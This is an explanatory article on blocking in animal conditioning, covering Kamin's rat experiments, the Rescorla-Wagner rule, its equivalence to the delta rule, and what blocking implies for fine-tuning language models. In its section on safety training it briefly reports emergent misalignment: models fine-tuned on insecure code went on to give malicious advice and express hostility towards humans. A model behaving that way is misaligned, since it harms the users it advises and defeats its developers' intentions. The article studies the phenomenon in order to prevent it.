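# Blocking in neural networks: how what is already predicted limits what is learned, and what this means for safety training

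## Blocking in conditioning, and the learning rule that predicts it

Blocking is a finding from animal conditioning. Once an animal has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns little about a second cue that later appears alongside the first, even though the second cue now precedes the outcome just as reliably. Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, reported the effect in the late 1960s. It was hard to reconcile with the usual account of conditioning, in which an animal connects a cue with an outcome if the two occur together often enough.

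Artificial neural networks also learn by correcting errors in prediction, and one of the oldest rules for training them is nearly the same as the rule two psychologists proposed to explain Kamin's results. So something like blocking may happen in networks too. If a language model's instructions, add-on weights or existing habits already account for its training examples, the rest of the model may have little left to learn from them. Some fine-tuning methods use this on purpose to keep a model from absorbing unwanted behaviour. It could also work against developers, if safety training leaves most of a model unchanged because something else was already producing the right answers. How far the parallel holds depends on the details of the animal result and the rule, so this section describes those first.

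### Kamin's experiment

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) measured fear in rats by how much it interrupted their feeding. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food pellets until each pressed at a steady rate. Then, four times in each two-hour daily session, a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock, typically of one milliampere. The cue was a white noise, an overhead light in an otherwise dark chamber, or both at once. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total for the cue and the three minutes before it. This "suppression ratio" is .50 when the cue has no effect and .00 when the rat stops pressing altogether.

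In the blocking group, the noise (cue A) preceded shock sixteen times. Then the noise and the light (cue B) came on together and preceded the same shock eight times. Finally, Kamin turned on the light alone. The table shows the results for this group and three comparison groups.

| Training before the test | Median suppression ratio to the light alone |
|---|---|
| Noise 16 times, then noise with light 8 times | .45 |
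| Noise with light 8 times | .05 |
| Noise with light 8 times, then noise 16 times | .25 |
| Noise 24 times, light never | .44 |

Rats that went straight to the compound learned to fear the light within eight trials, so the light was an easy cue to learn about. Because those rats had also had fewer shocks and less exposure to the noise, Kamin ran another group with the same trials as the blocking group in the opposite order. These rats feared the light more than the blocking group did (.25 against .45), even though four days passed between their last compound trial and the test. Rats that had never seen the light before the test scored .44, nearly the same as the blocking group, so this test detected no effect of the blocking group's eight trials with light and shock. Both scores are slightly below .50 because a light coming on in a dark box slightly disrupts a rat's pressing the first time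 it happens.

How often the light and shock occurred together cannot explain why the blocking group and the group with no pretraining feared the light differently. Both groups saw the light eight times, for three minutes each time, followed by the same shock. They differed in whether the noise already predicted the shock. Robert Rescorla, one of the two psychologists who developed the rule described below, later generalised the point. In *Pavlovian Conditioning*, he called the traditional description in terms of pairing inadequate and described conditioning as learning the relations among events.

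Kamin tried hard to eliminate the effect, but it persisted with a one-minute cue, with a three-milliampere shock throughout, and when the first cue was the switching-off of a background noise. Kamin's companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, adds that the light blocked the noise as effectively as the noise had blocked the light, and that tripling the compound trials to 24 left the suppression ratio at .45. H. M. Jenkins, a colleague at McMaster, got very similar results from pigeons working for food.

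Blocking depended on how well the noise predicted shock when the light was introduced. After four noise trials instead of sixteen, fear of the noise was still incomplete, and so was blocking (.26). Kamin then gave other rats the four noise trials followed by twelve presentations of the noise without shock, which almost eliminated their fear of it. In later compound training, these rats learned about the light roughly as well as rats with no pretraining. When the twelve presentations came after the compound trials instead, they did not increase fear of the light, so the learning had failed to happen during the compound trials.

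Kamin first guessed that the noise took up so much of the rats' attention that they never noticed the light. The data ruled out the simple version of this idea. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 on the first compound trial, before the rats could have learned anything from that trial's shock. When the compound ended without a shock, the rats began to tell it apart from the noise alone after a single trial.

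A more sensitive test also showed a small amount of learning about the light. Kamin ended the experiment with four trials that paired the light alone with shock, and measured how fast the rats came to fear it. Over those four trials, the median ratio was .28 for rats that had been through eight compound trials and .38 for rats new to the light. Rats that had seen the light on only the first of the eight compound trials also scored .28, so the first trial accounted for all of this learning. Kamin concluded that an animal learns from an outcome only to the extent that the outcome surprises it. The new light made the shock slightly surprising again on the first compound trial, but after that the noise fully predicted it.

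### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, gave the idea of surprise a mathematical form. They had presented it to Kamin and others at a McMaster conference in May 1969, according to a history by Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. After every trial, each cue that was present changes by

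ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

where

- Vᵢ is the associative strength of cue i, meaning how strongly that cue predicts the outcome, and ΔVᵢ is the change in it on this trial;
- αᵢ is the salience of the cue, higher for a bright light than for a faint noise;
- β is a learning rate that belongs to the outcome;
- λ is the most associative strength the outcome can support, which grows with the outcome's intensity and is zero when no outcome comes;
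- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is what happened minus what all the cues present jointly predicted. Computational neuroscientists often write it with other letters. In Braun (2020), *Lecture 9*, the prediction is v = w · u, where w is the learned strengths and u is the list of which cues are present. The error is δ = r − v, where r is the reward or punishment.

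The model predicts blocking because all the cues present share one error, which is λ minus the sum of their strengths. Once one cue fully predicts the outcome, no error is left to strengthen the others. If each cue instead had its own error, λ − Vᵢ, B would start from zero in the compound phase and gain strength as fast as A had, whatever A already predicted. Siegel and Allan describe the cues in a compound as competing for the limited strength that the outcome can support. In the model, the conditioning chamber is also a cue and competes with the noise and the light, but the examples below leave it out to keep the arithmetic short.

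### The rule worked by hand

Suppose αβ = 0.3 for both cues and λ = 1. Cue A starts at zero, so on the first trial the error is 1 and A gains 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7 and A gains 0.21, which brings it to 0.51. Each trial removes 30 percent of the remaining error, so after n trials A is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. After ten trials A is about 0.972 and the error is about 0.028.

Once B is added, each cue gains 0.3 times the error on every trial, so their sum gains 0.6 times the error and only 40 percent of the error remains for the next trial. The two cues split the remaining 0.028 evenly, so B ends at 0.014.

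The control group is first trained on a different cue, C, for ten trials, and then receives A and B together for the first time. C is absent from these compound trials, so it adds nothing to the summed prediction and the error starts at 1. B's strength ends at about 0.5, although the control rats have received as many outcomes as the blocked rats.

| Compound trial | Error before the trial, A pretrained | B after the trial | Error before the trial, C pretrained | B after the trial |
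|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.400 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.160 | 0.468 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.014 | under 0.001 | 0.500 |

The same calculations reproduce several of Kamin's side results. More compound training cannot raise B much, because A and B have only 0.028 left to share. With four pretraining trials instead of ten, A reaches only 0.76 and B rises to 0.12, a partial block. Returning A to zero before the compound phase restores the full error, and B reaches 0.5 again. Doing so afterwards leaves B unchanged, because the rule changes only the cues that are present and B is absent on those trials. The residual learning in Kamin's sensitive test also has a counterpart, since B makes 60 percent of its small gain on the first compound trial.

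The rule predicts associative strengths, while Kamin measured bar-pressing, so only the ordering of the numbers is comparable. One of Kamin's experiments also provides some evidence from individual animals. He pretrained rats on a faint 50-decibel noise, which left many of them incompletely suppressed when the light was added. Rats that were less afraid during the early compound trials later showed more fear of the light, with a rank correlation of −.58 between the two suppression ratios. This is consistent with the rule, because the less fearful rats had more prediction error left to learn from.

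### Overshadowing, unblocking and overexpectation

Blocking requires one cue to be trained before the other. In overshadowing, which Ivan Pavlov had described decades earlier, two cues trained together from the start each gain less associative strength than they would alone. If A and B are trained together for ten trials, each ends at 0.5, although either one alone would have reached 0.972. If one cue is more salient, it gains more. With learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, ten compound trials leave the strong cue at 0.75 and the weak one at 0.25, although the weak cue alone would have reached 0.65.

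Kamin found a lopsided case of overshadowing in rats. After eight trials with the light and a 50-decibel noise together, the light alone gave a ratio of .03 and the noise alone .42, though rats readily learn to fear that noise on its own. With a shock of four milliamperes, the overshadowing vanished and each cue stopped the pressing almost completely. Under the rule, the size of the outcome does not change how the cues divide the strength between them, so the explanation must be that even a small share of a much larger total is enough to stop a rat from pressing.

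Unblocking is the recovery of learning when the outcome changes. In the blocked case, A is at 0.972 when B is added. If the outcome doubles to 2 at that point, the error is 1.028 instead of 0.028, and B reaches 0.51 after ten compound trials instead of 0.014. That is about as much as B gained in the control group with an outcome of 1, but only half of the 1.0 it would reach there with an outcome of 2. When Kamin raised the shock from one to four milliamperes at the start of the compound phase, the ratio for the light fell to .14. Rats that had the four-milliampere shock from the start still showed blocking (.36, which did not differ reliably from the usual .45), so the increase in the shock mattered more than its intensity.

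Overexpectation is the rule's least intuitive prediction. Suppose A and B are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, and are then presented together, followed by the same outcome as before. Together they predict 2, but the outcome is only 1, so the error is −1 and each cue loses 0.3. Their strengths fall to 0.58 and then 0.53 over the next two trials, and settle at 0.5. Both cues lose half their strength even though the outcome followed them on every trial. Rescorla demonstrated such a loss in animals, and *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* takes it as evidence that learning is driven by the unexpected part of an outcome rather than the outcome itself.

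The rule fails to predict at least one of Kamin's own results. After sixteen noise trials, rats had sixteen more trials in which noise with light ended in shock and noise alone did not, so only the light distinguished dangerous trials from safe ones. Rats without the pretraining learned this easily, and suppressed to the light alone with a ratio of .13. The pretrained rats never learned to tell the two kinds of trial apart and showed no fear of the light afterwards. Under the rule, the safe trials should have reduced the strength of A, the noise, and so restored the error on the shock trials. With the rates used above, B, the light, would then have reached about 0.6. Blocking in these rats was stronger than the shared error alone can explain. Psychologists have proposed other mechanisms, including changes in attention to the cues, which is one reason to treat the rule as only a good first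 model of blocking.

### The same rule in engineering

Engineers had arrived at the rule a decade earlier, for different purposes. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described a pattern-recognising machine called Adaline. The operator drew a letter on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches, set one more switch to the desired answer, and read the error off a meter. The operator then turned seventeen dials, one for each switch in the grid and one for a threshold, by the same amount in whichever direction reduced the error, so that each dial removed one seventeenth of it. The operator repeated this routine, which Widrow and Hoff said required no thought, for each new letter.

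In symbols, Adaline computes y = Σwᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the signal from switch i and wᵢ is the setting of its dial, or weight. If d is the desired output and η the size of the step, training changes every weight by

Δwᵢ = η(d − y)xᵢ

Let xᵢ be 1 when cue i is present and 0 when it is absent. Renaming the weights as associative strengths, d as λ and η as αβ then gives the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Engineers call it the delta rule, the Widrow-Hoff rule or LMS (least mean squares). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described the connection in *Toward a modern theory of adaptive networks* (1981), and in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987) they called the two rules "nearly identical". One difference is that Adaline's switches sent +1 or −1, so a switch's weight changed even when it was off, whereas an absent cue in the Rescorla-Wagner rule keeps its strength.

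Psychologists soon applied the shared rule to human learning. Siegel and Allan recount an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which participants diagnosed invented patients from their symptoms. Given one particular symptom, people favoured the rarer of two diseases, although both were equally likely when that symptom was present. A one-layer network with the delta rule reproduced this systematic mistake. However, Dawson (2008) showed that the perceptron, another simple network of this kind, can make different predictions from the Rescorla-Wagner model about some conditioning experiments, because the two differ as algorithms despite their formal equivalence.

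In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) describe the delta rule as basically a step-by-step version of linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a weighted sum to data. Seen this way, blocking involves a regression with more than one solution. If A and B always occur together, a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B predicts the outcome perfectly, and so does a weight of 0.5 on each. Which solution the learner reaches depends on its starting weights. Its errors during compound training don't show which one it reached, so finding out requires testing B alone.

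### Terms from machine learning

Adaline's seventeen dial settings were its parameters, the numbers that determine how a network responds to an input and that training adjusts. A modern language model has billions of them. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the target outputs in the training data. For a network like Adaline, the usual loss is half the squared error, ½(d − y)². The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the loss fastest, and how steep that increase would be. For this loss, the slope along weight wᵢ is −(d − y)xᵢ, and a small step in the opposite direction is the delta rule. Networks with many layers are trained by the same procedure, called gradient descent, but the error is only one of several factors in their gradient.

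Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and in ordinary training the loss is low when the actual next token had a high probability. These probabilities depend on the earlier text, including the system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A system prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its parameters, and the developer can delete it at any time, much as an experimenter can switch a cue on for some trials and off for others.

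Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can change all of the parameters, but a very common approach that needs less computation freezes them and trains a small set of extra weights called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The adapter multiplies two thin grids of weights and adds the product to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which has nearly 17 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 needs about 131,000. Developers can train, freeze, attach or remove an adapter separately from the main model, which makes it a natural candidate for cue A.

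In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own responses instead of copying correct answers from the data. A person or an automatic grader scores each response, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many methods use the advantage, which is a response's score minus the expected or average score. A response that scores exactly as expected has an advantage of zero and contributes nothing to the parameter update, much as Kamin's rats learned nothing new from a fully predicted shock.

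Safety training loosely refers to the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers use to make a model refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and otherwise behave as they intend. Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite behaviour, sometimes by accident. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned models to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility towards humans in conversations unrelated to code, although nobody had trained them to do either. Much of the interest in blocking comes from the hope of stopping this kind of spread.

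Kamin's design carries over fairly directly to neural networks. The training target corresponds to the shock. A system prompt, an adapter or an old habit of the model can correspond to the noise, if it already produces the target when training begins, and the remaining parameters correspond to the light. Deleting the prompt or detaching the adapter is equivalent to Kamin's test trial. If one component of a network already predicts the training target, what do the other components learn, and what does the model do once that component is gone?

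## Other explanations of blocking, and how reliably it appears

The Rescorla-Wagner rule attributes blocking to the absence of a prediction error. Psychologists have also attributed it to changes in attention, to what an animal retrieves from memory at the test, and, in people, to deliberate reasoning. All of these accounts predict a weak response to B after training, but they differ on what the animal knows about B, and so on what could bring the response back.

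### Attention to the blocked cue

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue's salience α never changes. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that salience rises with experience if the cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls if it predicts the outcome worse. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) point out in *PALMS* that his original theory did not sum the cues' predictions. Cue B therefore keeps a large error of its own, and gains little strength only because its salience falls.

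Learned predictiveness favours this account. People see pairs of cues in which one cue reliably predicts a particular outcome and the other does not. When a new outcome replaces the old ones, people learn faster about the cue that used to be reliable. A fixed α cannot explain this difference. Bach Lab's *Benchmark list* (2026) includes the finding in its catalogue of results in associative learning, which it grades from AA (general across species and procedures) to C (narrow or inconsistent).

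John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed almost the opposite in 1980. In their theory, animals attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. In the later version that Fixman and colleagues implement, each cue present on a trial changes by

αₙₑₓₜ = γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ)α

ΔV = Sβαλ

where γ is the weight given to the latest trial and S is the cue's fixed intensity. (These equations cover learning that an outcome will come. The model has a separate term for learning that it won't.) The surprise on one trial sets the learning rate for the next. B is new on the first compound trial, so its α is high and it can gain strength. But A predicted that trial's shock, so α then falls.

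Two findings on Bach Lab's list support the Pearce-Hall theory, though both come from a limited range of procedures. Rats that have learned that a cue predicts a weak shock are slower to learn that it predicts a strong one, although the earlier training should have given them a head start. Blocking also weakens when the outcome gets smaller at the start of the compound phase. If the outcome halves when A's associative strength is 0.972, the Rescorla-Wagner error is −0.472, and B's strength should fall to about −0.24, so that B predicts a reduction in the outcome. In the Pearce-Hall theory, any surprise keeps attention high, whether the outcome is larger or smaller than expected.

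Both attention theories allow ordinary learning about B on the first compound trial, because the animal can't discover that B is redundant until the shock arrives. That fits Kamin's finding that his rats learned only a little about the light, all of it on the first compound trial. But Balaz, Kasprow and Miller reported in 1982 that a single compound trial was enough for blocking, as the shared-error theory predicts. Neither attention theory has displaced the other, and Fixman and colleagues also implement a hybrid that multiplies the two kinds of attention.

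The redundancy effect, found in both rats and people, is that a blocked cue produces a stronger response than an uninformative one. This is harder to explain by a shared error. Suppose A alone and A with B both precede the outcome, on intermixed trials. The only error-free solution gives A a strength of 1 and B, the blocked cue, a strength of 0. Suppose also that another cue, D, appears with C before the outcome and with E when no outcome follows, so that D is uninformative. With equal salience and all strengths starting at zero, the rule settles with D at one third, so it incorrectly predicts a stronger response to D than to B.

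### Backward blocking

In backward blocking, the compound of A and B is trained first, then A alone. Training A alone lowers responding to B, even though B is absent. Bach Lab gives the effect a grade of B, with evidence from fear conditioning in rats and from people's judgements about causes.

The basic Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce backward blocking because it changes the associative strengths of only the cues that are present. If compound training leaves A and B at 0.5 each, training A alone moves A towards 1 and leaves B at 0.5. Kamin's reversed-order group feared the light less than rats tested straight after compound training. This could be backward blocking, or the four-day delay before the reversed-order group's test may have weakened the fear.

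In 1994, Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman proposed fixing the rule by making a cue's learning rate negative when the animal expects the cue but it does not appear. If B's rate is −0.15 while A's is 0.3, B loses half as much as A gains and ends near 0.25. This fix requires the animal to remember that A and B occurred together, which the original rule does not.

### Failure to learn and failure to express

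Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel's comparator hypothesis (1988) also relies on that memory, but places blocking at the test instead of in training. During the compound phase, the animal learns that B goes with shock about as well as a control animal does. It also learns that B goes with A. At the test, B reminds the animal of the shock both directly and through A. The animal responds only to the extent that the direct link is strong compared with the route through A. Training A strengthens that route and so suppresses the response, whether the training comes before or after the compound phase. The hypothesis therefore explains backward blocking without assuming that what the animal learned about B changes.

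According to the error and attention accounts, the blocked animal has learned little about B, whereas according to the comparator hypothesis it has learned about B but doesn't show it. A weak response to B alone fits either explanation. Miller complains in *Challenges Facing Contemporary Associative Approaches to Acquired Behavior* that theorists have largely ignored this distinction between learning and performance. The distinction matters just as much for fine-tuned models, where an unwanted behaviour that no longer appears may be gone or only hidden.

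The best-known way to separate the two is to present A repeatedly without the outcome after blocking, and then test B. This weakens the route through A, so the comparator hypothesis predicts that the response to B will recover. Under the basic Rescorla-Wagner rule B should not change. The results conflict:

- Kamin found no recovery when he presented the noise without shock after the compound trials.
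- Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller (1999) did obtain recovery in rats by extinguishing the blocking cue.
- Holland (1999) found no recovery after extinguishing either blocking or overshadowing cues.
- Arcediano, Escobar and Matute (2001) reported a reversal of blocking in people.

Bach Lab grades recovery from blocking C, and lists it only for fear conditioning in rats.

Even a clear recovery of responding to B would not show that the animal or person had learned about B earlier, because they might have revised B during the extinction trials. In Van Hamme and Wasserman's repair, B's associative strength also rises when A stops predicting the outcome, and a person might reason that if A was harmless, B must have been the cause. Better evidence comes from manipulations that carry no new information about either cue, such as a delay, a reminder or a change of surroundings. Miguez and Miller (2022),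 in *Blocking Is Not 'Pure' Cue Competition*, report effects resembling renewal, the return of a response when the context changes, after both forward and backward blocking in rats. They conclude that interference between memories contributes to blocking alongside competition during training.

Retraining B and measuring how fast the response develops can also detect learning that a single test misses, as it did in Kamin's experiment. Failing to find recovery is weaker evidence than finding it, because a longer extinction phase or a different reminder might have produced recovery.

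### Reasoning about causes

People can show blocking because of inference. Suppose food A causes an allergic reaction, and A with B causes an equally strong one. B must be harmless if the effects of two allergens add up, but otherwise it might be an allergen whose effect A has masked. On the inferential view, as Jones, Mitchell and Zaksaite (2022) describe it in *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning*, the trials with A and B together are uninformative about B, so a low rating of B may express uncertainty instead of a belief that B does nothing.

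Tom Beckers and colleagues tested this idea in 2005 by changing whether people believed that the effects of causes add up. Blocking was stronger in people who had first seen two other causes together produce a larger outcome than either alone, and weaker in people who had seen two causes produce no more than one. The Rescorla-Wagner rule always adds the strengths of the cues, so it does not explain why experience with unrelated cues matters. *Reasoning Rats* (Beckers, Miller and colleagues, 2006) found that blocking in rats also depended on such experience.

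These beliefs do not always have a large effect. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023) reports a food-allergy task with 200 people, in which the average estimate for blocked foods was 0.51 when outcomes added up and 0.59 when they did not. The difference was not statistically reliable (p = .136). Instructions may matter more. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) found neither blocking nor overshadowing when people were not told to learn which cues went with which outcomes. According to Herrera, Alcalá and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events*, both effects appeared in the same task once people were told to learn the relationships. This is hard to explain if blocking follows automatically from the trials.

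### Dopamine and the missing error

Brain recordings provide evidence that does not depend on how an animal chooses to respond. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) reports that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons recorded in early experiments on monkeys fired in the pattern of a prediction error: more for an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and at their usual rate for a fully expected one.

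Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) used blocking to test whether these neurons follow the error or respond to any cue that has occurred with reward. Monkeys learned that picture A predicted juice and picture C did not. The experimenters then added picture B to A and picture D to C, and gave juice after both pairs. B and D preceded juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after C and D. In the tests, the monkeys expected juice after D much more than after B, and their dopamine neurons responded to D and hardly at all to B. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) reports that the neurons did not react when no juice followed B but fired when juice did, as would be expected if B did not predict juice.

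Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether the missing dopamine signal causes the missing learning by supplying the signal themselves. They taught rats that a sound predicted sugar water, then added a visual cue. On trials with both cues, they used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire in response to light, to stimulate one group's dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, when the neurons would normally have been quiet. Control rats received the stimulation at other times. When the visual cue later appeared alone, the rats that had been stimulated as the sugar arrived went to the sugar port more than the controls did.

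This result is hard to explain if blocking arises entirely at the test, because a brief change during training restored the response. But it does not show that the dopamine signal is exactly the Rescorla-Wagner error, because the stimulation could also have kept attention on the new cue, as Pearce and Hall would predict, or acted as a larger reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) provides evidence against the larger-reward explanation. In three experiments, researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats associated the cues with the events that followed, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves.

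*Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) describes an effect in crickets called "auto-blocking". Crickets were trained to associate an odour with an outcome while a drug interfered with the chemical signal for that outcome. They did not learn to respond to the odour, and still did not when training resumed without the drug. Terao and Mizunami's explanation is that the crickets had learned to predict the outcome but not to respond, so the outcome no longer surprised them. Competition between cues cannot explain this, because the odour was the only cue.

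### Fifteen failures to replicate

In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) wanted to find a dependable blocking procedure for studying the brain. They ran fifteen experiments in mice and rats, closely following published methods. The blocking group first learned about A and the control group about C, and then both groups received A with B. None of the experiments produced statistically significant blocking. The combined results were about eight times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The last experiment repeated a published study step by step with 60 rats, and had an estimated chance of over 90 percent of detecting an effect of the published size. The blocking group responded more to A than the control group did, as expected, but the two groups responded equally to B.

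Maes and colleagues suspect that publication bias and poor control groups have made blocking look more reliable than it is. They object to control groups that, like Kamin's main one, received fewer shocks than the blocking group. They also criticise designs like that of Waelti and colleagues, because training C without reward may make it a weaker competitor later. The difference between B and D could then come from more responding to D rather than less responding to B. They still do not doubt that blocking exists. When they added eleven earlier effects from their own experiments, the combined evidence favoured blocking by more than 100 to 1.

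Soto replied in a 2018 commentary, *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, that most of the failures were unsurprising. In newer theories, an animal can treat a compound partly as a single new thing instead of the sum of its parts, especially when the parts are similar. What it has learned about A then transfers only partly to the compound, so the outcome is again somewhat surprising and blocking is weaker. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues disagreed in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (2018).

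| Experiments | Soto's explanation | Reply by Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in rats, with A and B both sounds | Similar cues weaken blocking | Others have found blocking with similar cues; where records existed, responding did not drop reliably when B joined A |
| Three with a sound and a light | Control animals barely responded to B, so blocking could not lower the response | Agreed |
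| Two in mice, with a light as A and a tone as B | Chance, or a tone too noticeable for a light to block | Each had an estimated 99 percent chance of detecting blocking |

Maes and colleagues make the stronger argument about prediction. The theories Soto cites predict a complete absence of blocking only if animals treat the compound as entirely new, or treat A, B and the compound as the same thing, and the theories give no way to tell in advance when that will happen. Maes and colleagues' statistical argument is weaker, because they calculated the chance of detecting blocking from published effect sizes, which would be too large if publication bias is as common as they suspect.

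Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, added that Maes and colleagues averaged responding over as many as ten test trials without the outcome, while Kamin used only the first. Responding fades over such trials in both groups, so averaging could shrink a difference that was present on the first trial. Seraganian also objected to the reliance on one kind of control group and to the use of cues that differed greatly in salience.

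Some of the conditions that limit blocking and related effects are now known. Soto cites an experiment in which a light blocked a sound in mice only if training with the light continued well after their responses had stopped improving. Herrera and colleagues found that overshadowing in people playing a video game disappeared when a delay separated the cues from the outcome. Pretraining can instead increase learning about the added cue, a result called augmentation. *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity* (Alcala et al., 2023) cites a proposal that the effects of compound training range from competition between cues to facilitation, with no interaction in the middle.

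Researchers on both sides therefore treat blocking as real but dependent on conditions. *Benchmarks for Associative Learning Models*, the survey behind Bach Lab's list, identified 94 well-supported findings, of which only 16 held across species and types of learning. Forward blocking was not one of the 16, but it received an A, the second-highest grade, with a note that augmentation sometimes occurs for reasons not yet fully identified. A learner that corrects errors therefore need not show blocking in every setting. To demonstrate blocking in a new kind of learner, an experiment needs a control with equal training on a different cue, and a test of B alone.

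## When gradient descent should produce blocking

The delta rule applies to a one-layer network trained on squared-error loss. Language models have many layers and usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Blocking still follows from the gradient if the network adds the output of a new component B to that of an earlier-trained component A, but how strong it is and how long it lasts depend on the loss, the optimizer and the number of layers in B. The numbers below are calculated for simplified models, except where a named work reports measurements from trained networks.

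### The gradient for two components

Take a model that answers a yes-or-no question. A and B each produce a number, a and b. Their sum is the logit, a score that the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability of "yes":

p = σ(a + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b))

Let y be 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The loss L is −log p in the first case and −log(1 − p) in the second. In both cases, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y. By the chain rule, the gradient for any parameter θ of B is

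∂L/∂θ = (p − y) × ∂b/∂θ

The first factor in B's gradient is the residual, which is the Rescorla-Wagner prediction error with the sign reversed, because training steps against the gradient. The second is B's sensitivity, or how much B's output changes when θ changes. A and B share the residual, and A affects B's gradient only by changing p.

Suppose the right answer is yes and B starts at zero. Without A, p is 0.5 and the residual's size is 0.5. If A alone gives the right answer a logit of 4, p is 0.982 and the residual's size falls to 0.018. B's sensitivity is the same in both cases, so its first gradient is about 28 times smaller with A than without it.

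With more than two possible answers, each answer has its own logit and its own residual, which is its probability minus 1 if the answer is correct and just its probability if it isn't. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) derives both this version and the two-answer one. A given logit blocks much less when there are many answers. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, if A gives the right token a logit of 4 and all the others have a logit of 0, the right token's probability is only 0.001, which leaves nearly the whole error for B. A would need to give it a logit of about 14.8 to reach the 0.982 that a logit of 4 gives with two answers. The probability is therefore a better guide than the logit to how much A will block, and a developer can measure it before training by running the model with A in place.

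### Three conditions, and how they fail

Blocking requires that A is active on the examples that train B and already predicts the same target. The outputs of A and B must also combine before training computes the error.

Much of the blocking is lost if A is missing from even a small share of the examples. If A contributes its logit of 4 on 90 percent of the examples and is absent from the rest, B's average first residual is 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.066. That is only 7.6 times smaller than 0.5, and three quarters of it comes from the examples without A.

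A cannot block B if each has its own loss, because B's error then doesn't depend on A. This is the case when a developer trains two models separately and averages their answers afterwards. Blocking is also weaker when A and B are trained together on the average of their probabilities instead of the sum of their logits. For example, if A gives the right answer a probability of 0.982 and B starts at 0.5, averaging makes B's first gradient only a third smaller than if A had also started at 0.5.

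Real networks often combine signals in ways that are not simple sums. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, studied DeltaNet, a design in which a layer keeps a memory of the text and updates it by the delta rule as the model reads, while the trained weights stay fixed. At the update rates that one-layer models learned in training, the rule predicted that pretraining A would cut the response to B by 96 percent. Qiao measured a cut of 47 percent inside the layer. Nearly all of the shortfall arose because the layer did not represent A and B together as the sum of the two. Soto made a similar argument about animals that treat a compound partly as a new cue.

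A can also multiply B instead of adding to it. If the logit is a × b, the gradient for B becomes

∂L/∂θ = (p − y) × a × ∂b/∂θ

and a strong A makes B learn faster at first. With b at 0.1, raising a from 1 to 4 makes B's gradient 3.4 times larger. If a is 0, B learns nothing, however large the error. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, work through the same arithmetic for a single weight that they replace with a product of two. Gating of this kind could easily pass for blocking, because switching A off at the test would also silence everything B had learned. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses networks in which gates determine which pathways are active. A system prompt probably both adds and gates, since it supplies information of its own and also changes which parts of the model respond to the rest of the text.

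A might also switch B's units off. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero and pass no gradient back when their input is negative. If A pushes the input to B's units below zero, B will not learn even from a large error. This isn't blocking, because the prediction error is still there.

Finally, A has to predict what the training data contain. A prompt for insecure code makes security flaws likely, but it doesn't predict the variable names or comment style. Each token has its own residual, so the rest of the model can still learn those details. If A confidently predicts the wrong answer, with a logit of −4, the residual rises to 0.98 and B's first gradient is nearly twice as large as it would be without A.

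### Cross-entropy, hinge loss and weight decay

Under cross-entropy, the residual shrinks but never reaches zero, so B keeps learning slowly. The table tracks the probability that B assigns to the right answer when A is absent, given a learning rate of 0.1, a sensitivity of 1, and A frozen at a logit of 4 during training.

| Training steps | B trained without A | B trained with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
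| 100 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

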